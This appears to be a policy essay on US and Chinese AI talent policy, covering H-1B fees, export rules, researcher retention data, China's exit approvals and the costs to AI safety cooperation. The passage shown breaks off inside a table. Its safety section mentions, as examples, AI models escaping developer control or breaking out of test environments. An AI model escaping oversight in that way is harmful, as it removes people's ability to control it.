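In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin voided the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a suit by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court refused to pause his order in July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump still renewed the fee in September (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026), and a second judge blocked it on October 1 (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026).

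The Department of Homeland Security had proposed a separate fee in August, which would affect different people. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026) describes the fee as a way to pay part of the cost of running the immigration system.

| | Fee of September 2025 | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Company hires someone from abroad | Pays | Pays |
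| Company hires a foreign graduate already in the country | Usually exempt | Pays |
| University hires someone from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| State in late 2026 | Blocked in court | Proposed; comments closed September 24 |

The proposed fee would be worse for keeping AI researchers because it would apply to students who have just finished their training at American universities. It would cover petitions to change a person's status inside the country (Cardman, 2026, *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*).

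An H-1B worker can usually stay for six years, and the employer wouldn't pay the fee again for an extension. Spread over six years, the fee comes to about $17,200 a year. That is 11% of an engineer's $150,000 salary, but less than 2% of a researcher's $1 million salary. A frontier developer could easily afford the fee, but a start-up might not be able to.

The fee wouldn't apply when a worker who already counts against the cap changes employer, according to Alma, an immigration services company. Unlike the larger company, the start-up would therefore also risk paying $103,265 for an engineer and losing her a year later to a richer laboratory, which wouldn't owe the fee. The Institute for Progress expects demand to fall so far that some of the 85,000 visas could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

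Neither fee is much use for denying a rival access to frontier AI, because an employer pays the same for an engineer from India as for one from China, regardless of any military ties.

### What a foreign researcher may see at work

A visa lets a researcher take a job but doesn't determine which technology her employer may show her. Sharing export-controlled technology with a foreign employee is a deemed export, which may require a licence from BIS. The sharing can happen through a conversation, a drawing or a look at source code. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an engineer who was born in Shenzhen and became Canadian as Canadian. American permanent residents don't count as foreign.

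Most university research needs no licence because fundamental research is exempt. The exemption covers work in science, engineering and mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish, provided they haven't accepted limits on publishing it. A sponsor may check a paper for its own trade secrets or delay it briefly to file a patent, but the exemption no longer applies if the sponsor can veto publication of the results.

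Suppose a Chinese doctoral student in California is designing an AI chip and will publish the design. Her professor can discuss every detail with her. But if a chipmaker sponsoring the project wants to give her unpublished instructions for its manufacturing process, it probably needs a licence, even in California, because the instructions aren't a result of the research. If she later becomes a permanent resident, the chipmaker can share them without one.

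Frontier AI developers publish little of their best work, so the research exemption applies to less of it. But the control list covers chips and chipmaking much more fully than methods for training language models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, and that May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Developers mostly have to decide for themselves which employees can access their weights and training code.

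Employers can check an applicant's history, ask about undisclosed jobs and give each team access only to what it needs. American law limits these measures by forbidding most employers to discriminate by national origin. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case after it combined export checks with hiring paperwork and demanded extra documents from permanent residents.

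A developer that avoided Chinese-born researchers would also lose many of its staff. 凤凰网 cites an Economist analysis that found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggesting that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

### China's offers

Since October 2025, China's K visa has let young foreign science and technology graduates enter without an employer to sponsor them. China also offers large research grants, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), and Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* mentions relocation packages.

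Chinese companies recruit directly in the United States. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS 2025, a top AI conference, in San Diego. ByteDance's recruiters spoke English and Chinese. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist.

Pay is still higher in the United States, where Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large as those at big Chinese technology companies, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Lee adds that returnees face bureaucracy and political constraints, and some lose foreign collaborators. Beijing also limits some AI researchers' travel, which is unlikely to help recruitment. So far China has done much better at keeping its own graduates than at attracting foreigners.

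### Where researchers ended up

The clearest evidence on retention comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The study used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, which accepted about a fifth of submissions. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

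The sample has only 100 people, so the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. It also leaves out everyone who went home before 2019 and everyone who never came, so it measures how well the United States keeps researchers, not how well it attracts them.

Larger surveys show similar rates. Simon cites National Science Foundation data in which 85% to 95% of Chinese science and engineering PhDs from the early 2000s to the late 2010s were still in the United States five years later. For the classes of 2017 to 2019, 83% remained in 2023. Today's students may be less inclined to stay. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70% of the AI researchers in the student's circle stayed, though that is one person's impression.

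The bigger change is in who comes. The table combines Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019 with later ones from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
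| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of China-educated authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Small differences between the columns mean little, but no plausible error would reverse the trend. Ma and Yang used AI tools to classify 10,280 authors, many times the size of the 2019 sample. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share in 2022 at 42% instead of 46%. A separate count by The Economist, reported by 凤凰网, found that 51% of authors in 2025 had started out in China.

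Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese researchers stay home because AI jobs in China are easier to find and American visas are harder to get. Their data can't show how much each reason contributes. About three-fifths of the China-educated authors also did their graduate studies in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, so many of them may never have considered applying for an American student visa. The latest American restrictions probably haven't had their full effect yet, because many of the 2025 authors chose where to study or work years earlier, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out.

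Ma and Yang also report that in 2025 there were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio is based on where people were working, regardless of when they had moved, so a Chinese researcher who returned home in 2025 doesn't appear in it as a move to China. News reports have misread it. The New York Times wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers in the US, only one in China had "made the opposite journey", and IANS turned this into a count of moves between the two countries.

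The ratio is also large partly because China produces so many researchers. Authors with Chinese first degrees outnumbered those with American ones by 4.4 to one (57% to 13%). If both groups had been equally likely to be in the other country, the ratio would have been 4.4. It was 30, so a Chinese-origin author was about seven times as likely to be in the United States as an American-origin author was to be in China.

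### DeepSeek's researchers

In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found career records for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions.

Because 85 authors could not be traced, the share who had spent their careers in China could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the 85 had, to 65%, if all of them had. Either way, a large part of a frontier developer's staff had never been subject to an American visa decision.

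American experience was still valuable to DeepSeek. The 80 authors with some American affiliation had the most citations on average, and only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. These researchers may have been exceptional before they went abroad, though. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, but this figure doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers stay in the United States. Johnston and Zegart studied the staff of a Chinese company, so Chinese researchers who had settled at Google or Stanford could hardly appear in their sample.

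### Shutting out all one hundred

Of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's data, 87 stayed in the United States and ten went to China. Had the United States refused all 100, it would have lost the 87 and kept the ten from gaining American experience, but those ten might have worked in China anyway.

A ban would also have left many of the other 90 in China. Suppose that 69% of those refused had worked there, the same share as among China-educated authors in 2025. China would have had 69 of the researchers instead of ten. If American experience makes a returnee m times as productive as the same person would have been without it, admitting all 100 helps China more than refusing them only if

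10 × m > 69

so each returnee would have to become about seven times as productive. If only 30 of the 100 had stayed in China and the rest had gone to countries such as Canada or Britain, m would still have to exceed 3. And this counts only China's side. The United States would lose its 87 researchers in either case.

The strongest reply is that researchers aren't interchangeable. The ten returnees include Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Two of the ten founded companies, two took leading AI roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Counting Yang as one-tenth of the group badly understates what China gained.

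If the other nine returnees count as one ordinary researcher each, Yang's American years would have to be worth about 60 ordinary researchers for the ban to leave China worse off. That isn't absurd for the founder of a frontier laboratory. But the figure can include only what Carnegie Mellon added to the talent he already had, and Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek without an American education.

Exceptional people also stay in the United States, or move there later. He Kaiming co-wrote the paper on residual networks, a design that nearly all large models now use, while working for Microsoft in Beijing. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind.

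Officials would do better to refuse only the future returnees, if they could identify them. A test that spotted 70% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else would flag seven of the ten returnees among the 100, along with 18 other people, so nearly three-quarters of the refusals would be mistakes. Officials have no test that good. Yang was a promising graduate of Tsinghua, which isn't one of the Seven Sons, and nothing in a 2015 application could have shown that he would start a rival to OpenAI eight years later.

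### Effects of visa limits and prosecutions

Sudden policy changes give researchers a better way to learn what restrictions do. The most studied is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent. Many of the cases against scientists failed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

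According to Times Higher Education, a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The timing is consistent with prosecutions driving people out, but the rise began long before 2018, and Chinese research budgets were also growing.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by the economists Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon, Raviv Murciano-Goroff and Jiusi Xiao, comes closer to isolating the effect of political tension. They compared ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. They were more likely to go to another English-speaking country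 instead. Ethnically Chinese scientists who remained in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive.

If these effects applied to a group like Sheehan and Zhuang's, 84 of every 100 students who would have come would still do so. Their stay rate would fall by 4%, from 87% to about 84%, so the country would keep 70 of the original 100 instead of 87. Most of the loss would happen before anyone arrives, where a study of people already in the country can't detect it. The estimates cover tension in general, though, and don't separate the effect of prosecutions from that of visa delays or hostile rhetoric.

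Limits on work visas can also push hiring abroad. In separate research, Glennon studied the fall in the H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004 and the lotteries that followed a few years later. American multinationals that depended more on the visas responded by hiring more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Most of the companies she studied were not AI developers, and a frontier laboratory may want its researchers in one place for secrecy. But a company with an office in Toronto can easily put an engineer there if the fee or the lottery keeps her out of California. If the office is in Beijing, the restriction moves American know-how to China, which the United States is competing with.

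### The security case and its limits

Supporters of restrictions point first to theft. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, so officials could pressure a researcher who had no wish to spy, perhaps through family at home. Simon, who favours openness, accepts that theft, illicit transfers and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real risks and that sensitive fields need tighter controls.

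The knowledge that researchers acquire legally may be the larger concern. Lee told Times Higher Education that her strategic worry is the tacit knowledge a researcher takes along, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. No export licence covers that knowledge, and a returning professor can teach it to hundreds of students. On this view, a laboratory is training its competitors even if it never loses a file.

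Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that it is hard to imagine theft on a scale that would match that contribution. He also conceded that nobody knows how many researchers are spying. Supporters of restriction can fairly say that one stolen set of model weights could be worth more than years of ordinary papers. But a visa ban wouldn't stop hackers, or an American employee who needs money, from stealing the weights.

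Screening for spies also runs into the base-rate problem, more severely than screening for returnees. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 63,000 Chinese students of mathematics and computer science intended to steal secrets, an interview that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag about 50 would-be thieves and 1,250 innocent students. Only one refusal in 26 would be correct. The refusals might still be worthwhile for a laboratory that handles weapons data, but for a degree in machine learning they would mostly turn away future American researchers.

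Screening applicants by project causes fewer of these mistakes than screening them by nationality. Simon proposes openness by default for education and fundamental research, with safeguards for clearly defined sensitive fields. In practice, that would mean closing the gap in the 2020 proclamation by treating military-linked applicants the same whether they apply to a university or a company, and judging them by recent work rather than a first degree from years ago. Developers would limit access to weights and unpublished training code to employees who need it, regardless of nationality. Such a policy would not include the proposed H-1B fee, because the fee would charge employers for keeping the researchers the United States most wants to stay.

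This approach would still let people like Yang take some tacit knowledge to China. The United States could prevent that only by giving up most of the researchers who stay. Judging by the DeepSeek data, doing so would keep less knowledge from reaching China each year, because more of China's best researchers never leave.

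## Restricting who may leave or work for a rival

Visa rules affect only the researchers who want to come, but a government can also restrict the people it already has. China now makes some of its AI researchers ask permission before they travel. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Taiwan and South Korea prosecute engineers who take chip secrets abroad.

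### Travel approvals at private AI companies

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Most of what outsiders know about these approvals comes from Bloomberg, whose sources asked not to be named. According to the full text in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), the people affected include start-up founders, researchers and executives, and officials choose them more for their importance to the country than for their rank or employer.

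China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Extending these restrictions to private companies is new. Some AI engineers already had to report their trips, but they didn't necessarily need permission. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies answered Bloomberg's questions, and nobody has published how many people are on the list.

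The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, citing Bloomberg, that researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers. ThePrint's version mentions confiscated passports only at state-owned companies, so this detail is less certain than the travel approvals.

According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel, even for short trips. Bloomberg noted that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether every listed person's family was affected. Its sources expected the list to grow.

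### What the published regulation allows

A State Council regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on September 15, 2026. It differs from the travel approvals on almost every point, though news coverage often treats the two as one policy. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides the text in Chinese and English.

| | Published regulation | Reported travel approvals |
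|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Official text | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Who is affected | Citizens who break export control or technology trade rules | Important AI and chip staff, and some of their families |
| Reason | The violation may endanger industrial or technological security | The person's value to the country |
| Effect | No travel abroad, with no fixed end date | Each trip needs permission |
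| Who decides | The commerce ministry and other central departments | Agencies that Bloomberg did not name |
| Explanation to the person | Written reasons and ways to appeal, with exceptions for national security and criminal cases | Officials tell the person; no appeal is known |

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval and that nobody can be stopped from leaving merely because of their job or employer. If they are right, the regulation can't be the legal basis for the approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it offers even less basis for restricting an executive's child who has broken no rule.

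The regulation could still apply to many researchers, because it is easy to break a technology export rule without leaving the country. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as a transfer abroad.

If an engineer in Hangzhou describes an unpublished training method to a friend in Toronto on a video call, and the method is on China's export control list, the commerce ministry could bar her from leaving the country indefinitely. The current list covers few AI technologies, so she is probably safe today, but the October 2026 draft would add 23.

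### The official justification and the human-rights objection

Chinese officials say the regulation is aimed at lawbreakers. The National Immigration Administration told Global Times that tourism, study, family visits and business trips would not be affected (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). The newspaper objected to a Reuters report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), that the rules barred people "deemed a potential threat" to technology security. The regulation's text supports Global Times on this point, since it requires a violation as well as a threat.

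Global Times also points out that other countries restrict travel for security reasons. Australia can cancel the passport of someone it reasonably suspects would harm security, and the US State Department can refuse one to a person whose activities abroad seriously damage national security or foreign policy. These are fair comparisons with the published regulation, but they don't justify the reported approval requirements, which apply to people who aren't accused of anything.

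Critics of the regulation worry about how much discretion it gives officials. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without the promised notice. They might learn of a ban only at the airport. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would know how China uses its "wide remit" only once there were cases.

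The human-rights objection applies even if officials act carefully. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has not ratified, lets states limit that right for national security, but only by law and as far as necessary. The published regulation at least meets the requirement for a law, while an unpublished list of valuable people and their children does not.

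### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The American rule of October 2022 leaves people free to travel but restricts what they may do for a rival. Export controls normally apply to goods and technology, so before the rule an American engineer in Wuhan could legally repair a Japanese machine that contained nothing American. The Commerce Department closed this gap by banning "US persons" from supporting certain Chinese factories without a licence, even when the equipment was entirely foreign. The term means much the same as it does in the outbound investment rules.

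The ban applied to factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. A smaller number of nanometres means finer circuits. Support included shipping equipment, servicing it and helping others to do so.

The rule took effect on October 12, five days after its publication, and companies reacted within days. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA had withdrawn staff stationed at Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash storage. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave.

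Nobody has published a reliable count of the engineers who stopped work. A popular social media thread falsely claimed that every American in the industry had resigned overnight. The Wall Street Journal found 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, but these were people at risk, not people who had left. One of them, Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC, stayed in his job. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen, although earlier reports had listed him as American.

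Washington soon narrowed the rule. In late October 2022 it explained that clerical work didn't count as support, and a year later it exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or many allied countries. The exemption allowed ASML's American engineers to do work they had been barred from for a year. The ban now falls mainly on Americans employed by Chinese companies.

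The factories kept making advanced chips. In September 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well past the limit in the rule. By early 2025 it had also found DRAM of about 16 nanometres from CXMT, China's leading maker of such memory. Chinese toolmakers gained customers, and revenue at one of them, AMEC, rose from 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024.

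The rule may still have had an effect. SMIC had been producing 7-nanometre chips before October 2022, and its low share of working chips is what one would expect after losing experienced help. But Washington restricted equipment sales on the same day and blacklisted YMTC two months later, so nobody can separate the effect of losing engineers from that of losing equipment. The talent rule's visible effect was the speed of the withdrawal. Its longer-term effect was probably small, since Chinese companies could train replacements, hire engineers of other nationalities or, like AMEC, keep a founder who changed citizenship.

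A similar rule for AI developers would have less effect. An American can generally take a job training language models at ByteDance today, as long as she brings no controlled technology, but few seem to have done so. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whom the Hoover Institution traced had never worked or studied outside China. Many of the others are Chinese citizens, and a rule on US persons wouldn't apply to them once they had returned to China.

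### Chip engineers in Taiwan and South Korea

In 2019 the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly estimated that more than 3,000 of Taiwan's chip engineers had moved to China, where some companies offered them several times their salary. Taiwan tightened its laws in 2022, making it a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison to obtain trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for a foreign power. People who work on such technologies with substantial government funding also need approval to visit China, both during the job and for three years after they leave it.

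Taiwan's restriction resembles China's travel approval requirement, but Taiwan's legislature passed it, the government publishes the list of technologies, and people can find out in advance whether it applies to them. It probably leaves out most engineers at privately funded companies.

Taiwan's best-known prosecution under the new law involved a Japanese company rather than a Chinese one. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former employees of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, with taking secrets about its 2-nanometre process. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, and prosecutors sought a 14-year sentence for him. Chinese companies continued to recruit Taiwanese engineers. In March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of hiring them illegally, including SMIC, which they accused of using a Samoan company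 as a front.

South Korea punishes leaks of "national core technology" with at least three years in prison. It also lets chip and battery companies ask the government to designate key specialists, if the specialists agree. Those designated can then sign contracts that limit moves to foreign competitors.

Prosecutions can come years after a leak. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, several of them former Samsung staff, over the leak of Samsung's DRAM process to CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which computer monitoring would not have detected. CXMT had been making such memory since 2023, and it would still have the process even if the defendants were convicted. Prosecutions may deter other engineers, but neither country has figures on how much.

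### Contracts and trade secrets in AI

Employers can also limit their staff's moves through non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for a set time. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce these agreements. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes lasting up to a year in Britain.

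If AI methods improve sixfold a year, a researcher's knowledge of the best training methods is far out of date after a year away, although her judgement about what to try next lasts longer. A Chinese non-compete might therefore protect DeepSeek from Alibaba better than an exit ban would, but Chinese courts would struggle to enforce it against an employer in California.

Engineers can join a rival once the restriction on doing so expires, as happened in the chip industry. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC engineer, went to work for Samsung, and a Taiwanese court barred him from that job until the end of 2015. In 2017, when no contract prevented it, he became co-chief executive of SMIC, where he led the development of its most advanced processes.

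Trade-secret protection has no time limit, but it covers only information the owner has kept secret, and the owner has to prove that someone took it. That is easiest when the person copied files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google didn't discover it until December 2023. A researcher who takes no files but remembers which experiments failed is much harder to prosecute, and that knowledge may be worth more to a new employer than the files.

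### Fewer departures now, fewer researchers later

China's approvals should reduce departures among the people on the list, but no public figures confirm this. There are individual cases, such as the exit bans on Manus's two founders, which Beijing lifted after the sale to Meta was undone. Future statistics will be hard to interpret because more and more of China's leading AI researchers were already staying home before the approvals began.

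Alarm about the rules is easier to document, but it does not show that people have decided to emigrate. A Beijing resident quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) said he had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about September 15.

Any harm to China from these restrictions is so far only predicted. Bloomberg expects ambitious engineers to choose between staying for good and leaving earlier in their careers, before officials take an interest in them. Alexander Yen, an Oxford researcher, warns in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* that returning to China can now mean losing the freedom to leave. Founders may also register and build their companies abroad from the start. So far, some founders have instead reported giving up plans to move after the Manus order, but they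 already had companies in China.

Suppose, as an invented example, that China has 1,000 senior AI researchers, that 30 would leave each year, and that the approval requirement stops 20 of them. Suppose also that 2,000 students a year finish suitable degrees and that one in five eventually becomes a senior researcher. If the requirement causes an extra 100 graduates a year to emigrate, or 5% of the class, China loses 20 future senior researchers, which offsets the 20 it keeps.

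These restrictions help immediately, but the harm takes years to appear. A government that expects the next three years to decide the AI race might accept them, even if it would regret them over twenty years.

Exit restrictions could hurt China sooner by discouraging researchers abroad from returning. About two-thirds of the DeepSeek authors whom the Hoover Institution identified as core had some experience outside China. If researchers like them had feared being unable to leave again, some might have stayed abroad, and China would have had fewer valuable researchers to restrict.

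Yen thinks democracies should not copy exit controls, but suggests that where the public pays for strategic training, governments could ask for cooling-off periods, repayment or reports on later jobs. Repayment is the mildest of these, because a researcher can leave after paying. A cooling-off period would slow the movement of know-how between allies as well as to China, unless it applied only to particular employers. The American rule on chip factories was eventually limited in this way, and would have caused less disruption if it had been from the start.

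## Counting the cost to cooperation on AI safety

An engineer who needs permission to leave China will find it harder to take her employer's secrets to California, but also harder to attend a workshop on keeping AI systems under human control. Investment and chip controls can also hinder cooperation on safety. Both China and the United States are worse off when this happens, because a model that escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist build a weapon could hurt people in either country, whichever one built it.

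### Four kinds of cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which countries acknowledge a common goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The American and British safety institutes collaborated on a joint testing exercise. American and Chinese academics also collaborate, but their governments have mostly coordinated.

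| Kind of cooperation | Example | Do people need to meet? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | A paper by authors in Pittsburgh and Beijing on detecting when a model deceives its users | Usually at the start; colleagues who know each other can continue by video |
| Shared testing methods | A common procedure for measuring a model's hacking skills before release | Not to share a published test, but often to learn to run it well |
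| Incident warnings | A message that a model has broken out of its test environment | Not once both sides have agreed what to report |
| Government talks | A regular meeting of officials | Yes, though officials rarely face the same visa and exit rules as researchers |

A laboratory in Shanghai can download an American safety paper without permission. Published weights even let outsiders test a model without contacting its developer, which is how Britain's AI Security Institute could measure the hacking skills of two Chinese models. Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models, because those models' weights are secret and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells access in China.

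Documents are worse at conveying tacit knowledge, such as how hard a tester should try to elicit a dangerous skill before concluding that a model lacks it. Two teams can follow the same written procedure and reach opposite conclusions because one gave up sooner.

### How each lever gets in the way

Entry and exit rules directly reduce contact, and their effects compound. A researcher at a leading Chinese developer may need approval from a Chinese agency to leave and from an American consulate to enter. If each independently approved four requests in five, only 64 of every 100 people invited to a meeting in San Francisco would arrive. Those absent would include some of the most useful guests, since China's travel approvals apply to the people who build its best models.

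Holding the meeting in a third country avoids the need for an American visa but not for Chinese approval. A video call avoids both, although Chinese lawyers warn companies that a conversation can count as a technology export.

Chip controls don't stop anyone from meeting, but they could reduce cooperation by convincing Chinese officials that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back. For example, CNAS proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove where the chip is. The same software could help two governments check that neither was secretly training a model they had agreed not to build. But in July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and this kind of software came under suspicion as a way for the United States to spy.

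Investment rules affect research least, because most joint research involves no purchase of shares. The exceptions are jointly owned and foreign-owned laboratories. Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998, and Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important AI papers since 2018, more than any other company. Meta's count is at least 28. The proposed replacement for Part 850 would probably ban American companies from opening a new laboratory like Microsoft's if it developed any AI system, though the existing laboratory could continue.

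### Counting joint papers

According to the alphaXiv study that Metz and Tan describe, American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues show that in safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

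Neither count can measure the effect of the controls. The safety data end in 2022, the year of the first chip controls, because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. The alphaXiv figures combine all the years since 2018, which would hide a recent fall. Papers also appear a year or more after the work begins.

Even a complete series could mislead, because these counts go by where authors work. Suppose ten Chinese researchers leave American universities for Beijing, and each writes two papers a year with former colleagues in the United States. Those 20 papers would have counted as purely American before the move, but now count as joint work. A policy that drove researchers out would therefore raise the measure of cooperation for a few years, until those collaborations ended. A better measure would count pairs of co-authors in the two countries who had never published together before.

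### Attendance since the travel approvals

Attendance at safety meetings would be a faster indicator, but the Chinese agencies don't publish their list of restricted people or their refusals. So when a researcher from Alibaba or DeepSeek misses a meeting, the organisers can't tell whether an agency refused permission, the employer objected or the researcher was busy.

The organisers of the NeurIPS conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6, 2026, could measure the effect by checking how many accepted papers have an author present. They could calculate this share separately for Chinese companies and Chinese universities, and compare both with 2025. The travel approvals reported in May apply mainly to company staff, so a drop among companies alone would suggest that the approvals caused it. The test would miss researchers who stopped submitting papers because they expected to be refused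 permission to travel.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

US sanctions rules disrupted NeurIPS at the submission stage. On March 23, 2026, the foundation that runs the conference published a handbook tying submissions to US sanctions law, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance, snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026). The affected companies included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision. Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting and reviewing papers for the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend.

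The organisers of NeurIPS, an AI conference, apologised on March 27, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reported. In its statement on author eligibility, NeurIPS (2026) said the handbook had linked to a US government sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed miscommunication with its lawyers and denied any intention "to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". The corrected policy matches those of other large computing associations and still admits only institutions and individuals that comply with the law.

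The four companies are all on a US Treasury list that bars Americans from buying their shares. The list doesn't forbid anyone to review their papers, but the Treasury's search tool covers it, which is probably how the companies were caught. If so, an investment restriction disrupted research by accident.

The same thing had happened in 2019, when the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US government blacklisted the company. IEEE reversed the ban within days, when the Commerce Department clarified the rule. Associations with cautious lawyers tend to ban too much, and they learn what the rules actually prohibit only after a public dispute.

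Chinese researchers had unusual bargaining power in this dispute. About 41% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 worked in China, so a full boycott would have removed roughly two in every five papers. A handful of Chinese participants in an AI safety workshop would not have that power, and they might stay away if the workshop's lawyers made the same mistake.

### Government agreements alongside new restrictions

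The October 2022 chip controls did not stop the United States and China from talking about AI safety. Their leaders discussed AI at a summit for the first time in 2023, and each later step in the talks came around the same time as a new restriction.

| Step on AI safety | Restriction within about a month |
|---|---|
| November 2023: the leaders take up AI at their summit | The US tightens its chip controls |
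| May 2024: officials hold a dialogue on AI in Geneva | The US revokes some licences to supply Huawei |
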